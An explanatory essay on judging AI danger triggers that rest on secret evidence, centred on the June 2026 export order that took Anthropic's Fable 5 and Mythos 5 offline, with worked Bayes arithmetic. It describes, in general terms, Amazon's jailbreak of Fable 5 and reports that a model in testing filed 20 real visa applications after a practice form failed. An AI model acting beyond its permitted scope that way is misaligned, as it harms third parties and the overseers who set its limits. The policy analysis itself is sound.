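# How to check AI danger triggers that rest on secret evidence

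## What an AI danger trigger is, and what changes when its evidence is secret

An AI danger trigger is a finding about an AI system, made by someone with authority, that sets off a drastic response, such as a developer pausing training, a government banning a model, or a company putting a system behind stricter safeguards. Governments and AI companies both make such findings, increasingly on evidence that outsiders cannot read because a government has classified it or a company keeps it confidential. Outsiders see the conclusion and the response, and have to decide how much to trust the evidence behind them.

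### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has four parts. The indicator is what somebody measures or observes, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. The threshold is the level of the indicator that counts as dangerous. Some person or body decides whether the model has reached that level, and a response follows if the answer is yes.

All four appear in President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The indicator is a model's performance on a classified set of tests, or benchmarks, of advanced cyber capability. The threshold is the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (frontier models are the most capable of their time). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, decides this after consulting other officials. The response is relatively mild. Developers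 who choose to take part give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and the order rules out treating the scheme as a mandatory licence.

In practice, a trigger may lack one of its parts. The export control order that took Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline that same month was far more drastic. But according to *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an opinion piece in the AI publication Transformer, the order followed a report of a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block) and rested on no formal testing or agreed threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In that case, one company wrote the threshold, held the evidence and made the finding.

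### False alarms, misses and base rates

When a trigger fires but should not have, that is a false positive, or false alarm. People use the term for three different situations, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion.

The reported danger may not exist. For example, an agency may report that a model can write a working computer worm, but the worm doesn't run. Or the danger may be real but below the threshold. The worm may run but be stopped by ordinary antivirus software, when the threshold requires one that gets through. Or the danger may be real but no greater than what other available models already pose. Withdrawing the model then hurts its users a great deal but delays an attacker by perhaps an afternoon, the time it takes to switch to a rival's product.

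If a model's dangerous ability adds nothing to what attackers can already do, whether the trigger was a false alarm depends on how the threshold is worded. If the threshold is absolute ("can write such worms"), the trigger fired correctly, and the real complaint is that the response applied to one model and not to others that were equally capable. If the threshold is relative ("adds to what attackers can already do"), the alarm was false. But under a relative threshold, every developer can argue that other developers' models already pose the same danger, and the industry as a whole can reach a dangerous capability even though no single model added much to it.

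Each situation also needs a different check. Repeating the test will show if the danger was never there. A checker must know the threshold to see that a danger falls below it, and must run the same test on competing models to see that the danger is not new.

The opposite error is a false negative, or miss, in which the danger is present but the trigger doesn't fire. Misses are harder to argue about because there is no decision to contest. They also tend to rise when false alarms fall. Requiring more proof, or letting more people object, will stop some false alarms and some correct ones, so anyone who proposes a check on false alarms should explain how it would affect misses.

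How much to believe an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how often the danger is present in cases of this kind before anyone considers the new evidence. Suppose a hypothetical test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. If 50 models in 1,000 are dangerous, the test flags 45 of them and 95 of the 950 safe ones, so about two in three alarms are false. If 500 in 1,000 are dangerous, it flags 450 dangerous models and 50 safe ones, so nine in ten alarms are correct. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is db / (db + f(1 − b)). An outsider who hears only that the trigger fired has none of these numbers. Insiders may not have a good base rate either, because there have been few frontier models and each generation differs so much from the last.

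That arithmetic assumes that the people interpreting the test are trying to get it right and are willing to be wrong. Politicization and groupthink can both undermine that assumption. Politicization is the bending of an assessment, or of how officials present it, towards what those in power want, even if they never say what they want. Groupthink is the tendency of a cohesive group to protect its agreement instead of testing it, and it can take hold even when everyone is sincere. *What AI Can - and Can't - Do for US Intelligence*, an opinion article on Iraq in The Cipher Brief, lists groupthink among the failings of the pre-war weapons analysis, along with "layering", in which analysts base one judgment on another and lose the caveats. Politicization and groupthink can lead people to overstate a danger or to understate it. For example, a government that dislikes a company will lean towards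 alarm, while a company with a release date to meet will lean towards silence.

### Two kinds of secrecy

Classified evidence is information that a government restricts by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Intelligence and defence agencies hold most of it. Proprietary evidence is information that a company withholds as a trade secret or for security. In AI, this includes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods, usage logs and internal test results.

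Governments and companies both have good reasons to keep such evidence secret. If an agency learned from an intercepted message or an informant that a foreign group was using a model to break into power stations, publishing the evidence could end its access to the messages or get the informant killed. A full public report of a jailbreak lets attackers use it until the developer fixes the hole. Publishing a benchmark made of cyber attacks carries a similar risk, and would also let developers train their models to the test. Companies worry about rivals as well as attackers. A detailed account of why a firm's models are improving so fast would partly show rivals how to make their own improve as fast. That would hurt the firm's business, and anyone who thinks the race itself is dangerous would see a wider harm in it too.

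Sometimes both kinds of secrecy apply to the same evidence. When the NSA tests a company's model under the June order, the government's test and the company's model are both secret, and the order places confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements on the government's access. As a result, neither side can disclose all the evidence alone.

Some material stays hidden without falling under either heading. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the government had classified the benchmarks and thresholds, while the framework for companies' participation was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026)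 listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director also declined to say which companies were taking part. Protecting sources may explain why the benchmarks are secret, but it does not obviously explain why the government would withhold an unclassified framework.

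Outsiders first lose access to the raw data. In a classified case, this means the intercepts, test questions and scores. In a proprietary case, it means the logs and often the model itself. Without them, nobody outside can tell whether a computer worm runs.

The tests that came out negative are a less obvious loss and possibly a worse one. Suppose a team runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one comes out positive is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A reader who sees all 20 results can shrug at the odd one out. A reader who sees only that one has every reason to be frightened. (A company anxious to reassure has the opposite temptation, to publish the 19.)

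Secrecy can also hide disagreement. In a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' formal joint judgment on a question, an agency may record that it disagrees and why. But readers without clearance cannot see that record while the estimate is classified, and an official who summarises the conclusion in public can leave the disagreement out. A company need not keep any document that would show disagreement, and its staff usually owe it confidentiality.

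Classification can shut out even the people who built the model. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, on the forum LessWrong, called it "egregious" that the government was classifying how the voluntary system would work, since most staff at AI labs have no clearance. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide what to share.

### Who makes the judgment in late 2026

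In the United States, several offices share the job. Under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. Mingyan Liu objects to this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that it leaves no outside party with the technical expertise to catch a mistake.

In October, Trump also announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members,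 according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Because the group is so close to the president, it is open to politicization whatever its members intend.

So far the White House AI task force's work looks more like gathering indicators than declaring triggers. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock, and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is to build a channel for labs to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

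During a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic reported this to the government itself. A warning system of this kind depends heavily on developers reporting such incidents, because the developer is often the only party that holds the logs.

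Companies make the remaining judgments, and may soon make them jointly. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) have signed a White House accord that commits them to internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects the task force to let the six set up a self-regulatory organisation. He warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that nobody will trust the companies if they alone define safety, choose what to measure and pick the judges.

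Nguyen and Liu propose much the same remedy, a role for federally funded research centres such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have the staff and the secure buildings. Liu argues that these centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. That is true and useful, but the centres Liu names work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to resist pressure from a company than from the government.

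### The comparison with Iraq

A notorious case of outsiders trusting a secret finding is the run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares it with AI policy in *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*.

In Shlegeris's account, George W. Bush had campaigned against nation-building, and the people around him disagreed about foreign policy when he took office. Vice President Cheney and Defense Secretary Rumsfeld wanted to use American power against hostile regimes, Secretary of State Powell was wary of upsetting allies, and others cared mostly about Russia and China or about domestic affairs. Shlegeris sees no chance that the administration would have invaded Iraq while it was divided this way. Iraq had no part in the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they left the administration terrified of a far larger attack, perhaps with smallpox,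 and made it much easier for people who already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein to argue for doing so.

Many officials came to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Shlegeris blames confirmation bias, political pressure, and possibly overcorrection by intelligence agencies that had underestimated Iraq's programmes before the 1991 Gulf War. People outside the administration then deferred too much to it, when much of its evidence was classified.

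The essay mentions that deference in only one sentence. Shlegeris is more interested in the shock, and in how an AI disaster well short of human extinction could empower whichever faction it seemed to vindicate. That could include the people most worried about an AI takeover, who might then choose bad policies or carry them out badly. The essay is only a sketch of the history. Shlegeris disclaims expertise, and one reader complained that it leaves out oil. But the sentence on deference is fair. Congressional reviews later found the sourcing weaker than intelligence officers had realised or let on, according to The Cipher Brief, and a public without access to the sources was badly placed to notice.

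The Iraq case resembles AI in more ways than Shlegeris describes. In both, the people who hold the evidence may have something to gain from the finding, and a body that recently missed a threat has reason to lower its threshold for declaring one. Trusting the government about Iraq was not obviously foolish. Iraq had built and used chemical weapons before, which made it seem likely to have them again, and it had obstructed inspectors, which looked like guilt. Shlegeris suspects that Iraq obstructed them to keep its regional enemies guessing and to resist what it saw as a violation of its sovereignty. A company that refuses to open its records may have equally ordinary motives, so its refusal is poor evidence of danger.

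The comparison with Iraq fails on testing, which the essay does not discuss. A model is a file, so anyone with access can give it the same request a thousand times, pass it to a second team that has not seen the first team's results, and try the request on a rival's model. Nobody could test Iraq this way, because inspectors could enter only if its government let them, and it relented only when invasion looked close.

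They did get back in, however, and the invasion went ahead anyway, so the chance to look again is of little use unless those in charge wait for the answer. Also, some AI triggers are not claims about what a model does when prompted. A report that a foreign service is already using a model against hospitals is traditional intelligence, and test runs can't show whether the informant was lying. A company that finds AI speeding up its own research is relying on internal records, or on what it expects of models it has not yet built.

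## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals worldwide. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anyone with access could test the part of the government's case about how Fable 5 responded to prompts, but testing the model could not confirm the part about who had been using Mythos.

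### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had offered an earlier Mythos model since April, only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could find unknown flaws in software and chain them into complete attacks, and Anthropic judged it too dangerous for the public. The plan was for members to patch their own systems before attackers found the same flaws.

The membership list was causing trouble before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut the firm off when the government asked. But Herrera and Nolan also summarise Washington Post reporting that the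 episode damaged trust and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public with much heavier safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected.

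Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in its first days, found a way around its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs. Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks, though Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that he does not directly oversee AI testing. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it does not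 name them or describe what they had found.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), and the models were offline by about 10 p.m. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump approved the decision. The shutdown came little more than a day after Jassy's call.

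### The reasons the government gave

The order was an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Commerce uses these letters to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of advanced chips to particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one this broad. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, because US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

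Bloomberg, which saw a copy of Lutnick's letter, reported in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that he cited a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries deploying the models. Both reports can be right, because Lutnick named the category of danger that the regulation he relied on requires but offered no facts to show that these models fell into it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns users from a short list of countries, whereas the order covered all foreigners, and that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

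Officials gave other reasons outside the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the administration also acted on a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak.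 A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the trouble was a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

These reasons call for different evidence and different remedies. A jailbreak can be reproduced and may be possible to block. If Mythos was dangerous because government networks were weak, nothing Anthropic did to Fable 5 would help, and the date of its return depended on how fast officials patched their own systems. Investigating a Chinese intruder would require access logs and customer lists. There is no test for seriousness. Officials may have sincerely acted for any of these reasons, or several at once, but Anthropic could not know which objection it had to answer, and outsiders could not know which claim to check.

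### The dispute over Amazon's report

During the dispute, almost nobody outside the government and the two companies had read Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute ended, says in general terms that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic dismissed the findings as "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", in a statement quoted by Reason. It said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic tested this over the next two weeks and reports that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models,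 could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

Anthropic chose which models to test, and it had a strong reason to want that result because it had filed to go public at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. But the claim would be easy to refute if it were false. The government had Amazon's report and could have given the same code to the same rival models. In Herrera and Nolan's account, officials replied that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but they did not cite a test in which the other models failed.

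Anthropic also sent the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She found that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work that people who protect software need from an AI model every day. She did not consider this a bypass and wrote that it "should never have triggered an export control". She added that nobody could meaningfully fix it, because any fix would make the model worse at defence.

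Her review is the best outside evidence on the report, but it is one person's reading. Anthropic picked her, she was campaigning against the order when she published, and she could assess only what Amazon had written, which may not have been everything the government had. Her argument also has a gap, since an attacker could use the same ability to spot weaknesses in code, as Kahn (2026) observes in Fortune. The fact that defenders do this work daily therefore doesn't settle whether a public model should do it for anyone who asks.

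Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and held it against her that Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief whom Trump had fired, praised her analysis. Yet she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and had earlier helped renegotiate an international export control agreement for the United States. None of the reported remarks identifies a mistake in her analysis. Anthropic might still have been wiser to choose someone the administration trusted, or better, to ask the administration to choose someone jointly, but it had little chance to do so with 90 minutes to respond.

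A larger group of experts objected to the order without having seen the report. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift it. About 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June, and nearly 150 by the next day, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that Mythos and similar models can find and exploit flaws well but are "not uniquely good" at it (SC Media, *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*), and that several other models could do what Amazon had shown.

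The signatures are good evidence of what the profession thinks of AI models in general, but they are little evidence about Amazon's report, which Moussouris herself acknowledged her colleagues had not read. The letter also claims more than Anthropic does. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and denies only that Fable 5, with its safeguards on, offers anything unique. The signers had a stronger case about what the jailbreak had reached. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that Fable 5 could not read the entire core of the Linux operating system and list its security bugs, and that Amazon was not claiming it could.

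It is still one side's word against the other's whether Amodei refused to fix the problem. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that "this is not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused. Both may be describing the same phone call, since a company that thinks a bypass is harmless will start by arguing, and an official with a deadline may take that as a refusal.

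### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, but the talks had stalled by the next day. On 26 June, Lutnick made the first concession by allowing a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. He said that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that it was not clear exactly how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

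On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide from 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's post on X saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is odd because Trump's executive order of the same month had ruled out mandatory licensing.

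Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes the request to an older model. So the problem could be fixed, at least in the narrow sense of blocking this technique, despite Moussouris's claim that nobody could fix it. Moussouris was right, though, that a fix would hinder defenders, because the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

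The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly justified the shutdown. CAISI's own account would be much stronger evidence than Anthropic's summary, but it may be hard to get. On 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) sent two White House officials a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

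### Was it a false alarm?

An alarm can be false because the danger is absent, is real but below the threshold, or is real but no greater than the danger other models already pose. Whether the order was a false alarm depends on which danger it was about, and the answer differs between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

There was some evidence of danger in Fable 5, since Amazon got past a safeguard and Anthropic thought the bypass worth blocking. There is much less support for the more alarming claim that Amazon reached the parts of Mythos that threaten national security. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Moussouris's description of the report is consistent with that, and no public example contradicts it.

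The government never named a threshold, so nobody can say whether the danger fell below it. The closest thing to one is an official's remark to Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That remark sets a standard for how capable a model is, but not for how severe a jailbreak has to be. Mythos 5 meets the standard by definition, even without a jailbreak, while Fable 5 meets it only if the bypass gave users access to Mythos's capabilities.

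After the order, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on going beyond existing tools, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right, and probably low on the range of attacks, since Anthropic calls it narrow. It might score higher on ease of discovery, because Anthropic had told officials that the technique was relatively simple. That simplicity helps to show that the jailbreak was nothing special, but it also means that others could stumble on it. The scale might have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June. But the companies drafting it have an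 interest in the scores because they sell models, and Anthropic, its main author, was embarrassed by the jailbreak that people will want to score first.

The strongest complaint is that the danger was not new. Anthropic's tests and the open letter both support this, and in a way so does Jassy's comment to Bessent that his worry extended to every lab's models. The administration nevertheless restricted one company. If the threshold was relative, based on what Fable 5 added to what attackers already had, the public evidence points to a false alarm. If it was absolute, based only on whether someone could get past the safeguards, the alarm was correct, but every frontier model would then have to trigger it too. Herrera and Nolan report that many AI security experts say all current models are open to some form of jailbreak and nobody has a technical fix.

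Mythos 5 users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. The order makes sense for Mythos 5 only if officials feared that the wrong people had access or would get it. That fear rests on intelligence that no outsider has seen about a China-linked group. The public record does not show whether the fear was justified.

### What officials may have known

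The government had better grounds for worry than its letter suggested. According to Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, said privately that Mythos had needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems" (Defense One, 2026). This account is second-hand, and it leaves out the conditions under which Mythos did this and whether Fable 5 could do the same. But an official who believed it would have reason to want time to harden government networks, and even a minor jailbreak would be enough to alarm them. Warner is unlikely to exaggerate on the administration's behalf. He told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about whether national security was driving the order (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

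The warning also came from a credible source. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, so it had little obvious reason to invent a problem, though it is unclear whether Jassy expected anything as drastic as export controls. Officials had to decide quickly about a model that was already publicly available and that its maker had described as safe only behind strong safeguards. A shutdown would do some harm, but they could reverse it later, which would not be true of a successful attack on a bank.

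In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary for export controls, defended the order before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said "It wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was CAISI's job. CAISI had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, so it may well have had results before Amazon's researchers started. That would answer the charge that the government acted on a rival company's word. But it would also raise the question of why the government had apparently let the release go ahead three days before the order. Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit approval.

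One explanation is that the jailbreak triggered the order but was not its main cause. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relays the Washington Post's report that the expansion of Glasswing had already put Anthropic on course for a conflict with the administration. Axios reports that the White House threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the order, over the customer with suspected Chinese ties. If so, Anthropic spent its time rebutting a report that was never the government's real concern. But the early preparations also fit a less flattering explanation, that officials already fighting with Anthropic over its Pentagon contract were waiting for a pretext. Sacks denied any connection with that fight.

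The public record shows that Amazon found a bypass, that officials demanded a withdrawal within hours, that Lutnick's letter gave no supporting facts, and that the models returned after Anthropic changed a safeguard and made promises. The public does not know what CAISI or the NSA had found before 12 June, whether a Chinese group ever gained access to Mythos, what the five other companies reported, or which of Anthropic's concessions persuaded Lutnick to lift the order.

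### Checks that were missing or came late

Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues, two Democrats and two Republicans in all, raised many of those gaps in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter they sent to Lutnick on 18 June. In twelve questions, they asked for, among other things, the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk, the technical evaluations and the names of the people who carried them out. They also asked whether the department had held other models to the same standard, who could restore access, and by what criteria. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary, so secrecy alone was no reason to withhold them.

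The government could have done the most good for the least effort by giving its reasons in writing. It presented its evidence orally, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), and the public accounts of it conflict. Just Security suggests that Commerce could have ended much of the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other models shared it. Commerce could have done this without publishing the jailbreak. If it had stated in one sentence that Fable 5 could do something dangerous that no other public model could, Anthropic and its rivals would have had a claim to test.

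The government still has not published a threshold for imposing or lifting this kind of order. The Center for Data Innovation warns that companies may become less cooperative and less open about vulnerabilities if they expect a recall in return. The government would then miss more dangers, since a company that finds a vulnerability in a partner's model may hesitate to tell the White House.

No reviewer accepted by both sides examined the evidence before the order took effect. The obvious candidate was CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the order and already worked with Anthropic. Both sides later relied on it, Kessler to defend the order and Anthropic to defend its safeguards. CAISI could have started on Thursday night by trying to reproduce Amazon's findings on Fable 5 and a few competing models, perhaps with Fable 5 paused for a day or two while it worked. Instead, the government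 based its decision on what Amazon told it, and the rebuttal relied on what Anthropic said about its own product. War on the Rocks argues for this reason that there should be a permanent review body, and that it should not presume Anthropic's claims are correct either.

Other departments had no formal chance to object. Kessler told the House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global reports. But the State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences. Commerce therefore needed less agreement from other departments to require licences worldwide than it would ordinarily seek before approving a licence for a single customer.

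Lutnick also imposed the order "until further notice", so he had no deadline for reviewing the evidence again, and Anthropic had to negotiate for a review that a deadline would have guaranteed. A two-week limit, renewable with new written reasons, would have expired on 26 June, the day he let the first users back.

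## Setting the threshold and the response in advance

The June order had no published threshold and no stated expiry date. To do better next time, officials have to decide in advance how likely a danger must be before they act, and what they will then do. They can calculate much of this once people agree on a few numbers.

### What one alarm is worth

In an invented example, a government uses a test like the one described earlier, which catches 90 percent of dangerous models and gives a false alarm on 10 percent of harmless ones, but only 2 percent of models are dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 18 of the 116 alarms (15.5 percent) are correct.

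Bayes' rule is quicker to apply with odds. The odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if the danger is present than if it is absent. A 2 percent chance of danger is odds of 1 to 49. The test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones, so a positive result is nine times more likely from a dangerous model. This raises the odds to 9 to 49, or a 15.5 percent chance.

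A second positive from an independent test multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 49, or 62 percent. "Independent" means that the tests err for unrelated reasons, so a harmless model that trips the first is no more likely than any other harmless model to trip the second. A second report that copies the first would be positive whether or not the danger was there, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 15.5 percent. Anyone who mistakes the copy for an independent test will put the chance at 62 percent. Analysts in effect made this mistake with Curveball, an informant on Iraq whose claims they counted more than once.

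The likelihood ratio also explains why a successful attack on a model can be weak evidence that the model is unsafe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of an attack procedure that works on 90 percent of unsafe models and 90 percent of safe ones. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so its success doesn't help distinguish an unsafe model from a safe one. Anthropic made much the same argument in June when it said in its defence that other models could write the same exploit.

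### One positive out of how many?

Now suppose that the government ran ten independent tests on a model and reveals only that one was positive. A reader who assumes it was the only test will calculate a 15.5 percent chance that the model is dangerous. But ten tests produce at least one alarm 65 percent of the time on a harmless model (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and almost always on a dangerous one. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.5, and the chance of danger is about 3 percent, barely higher than before the testing.

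That figure assumes the government would have announced any positive result and said nothing about negative ones. If it also disclosed that the other nine tests were negative, the chance of danger would fall to almost zero, because each negative divides the odds by nine. The government could therefore truthfully say "one test was positive" whether the chance of danger was 15.5 percent, 3 percent or close to zero.

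AI companies already select results this way, though usually to make a model look good. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, let a few companies test several versions privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) show that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points. Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model before one release. Yang and Chen (2026) use this case as a benchmark in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* and calculate that 27 versions could be worth anywhere from 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how alike they are, because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Safety tests also overlap, and if the ten tests in the example shared some of their errors, the chance of danger would be between 3 and 15.5 percent.

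### How likely is likely enough?

Call the chance of danger p, the cost of a false alarm C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN. Acting is a mistake if the danger is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Waiting is a mistake if the danger is present, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

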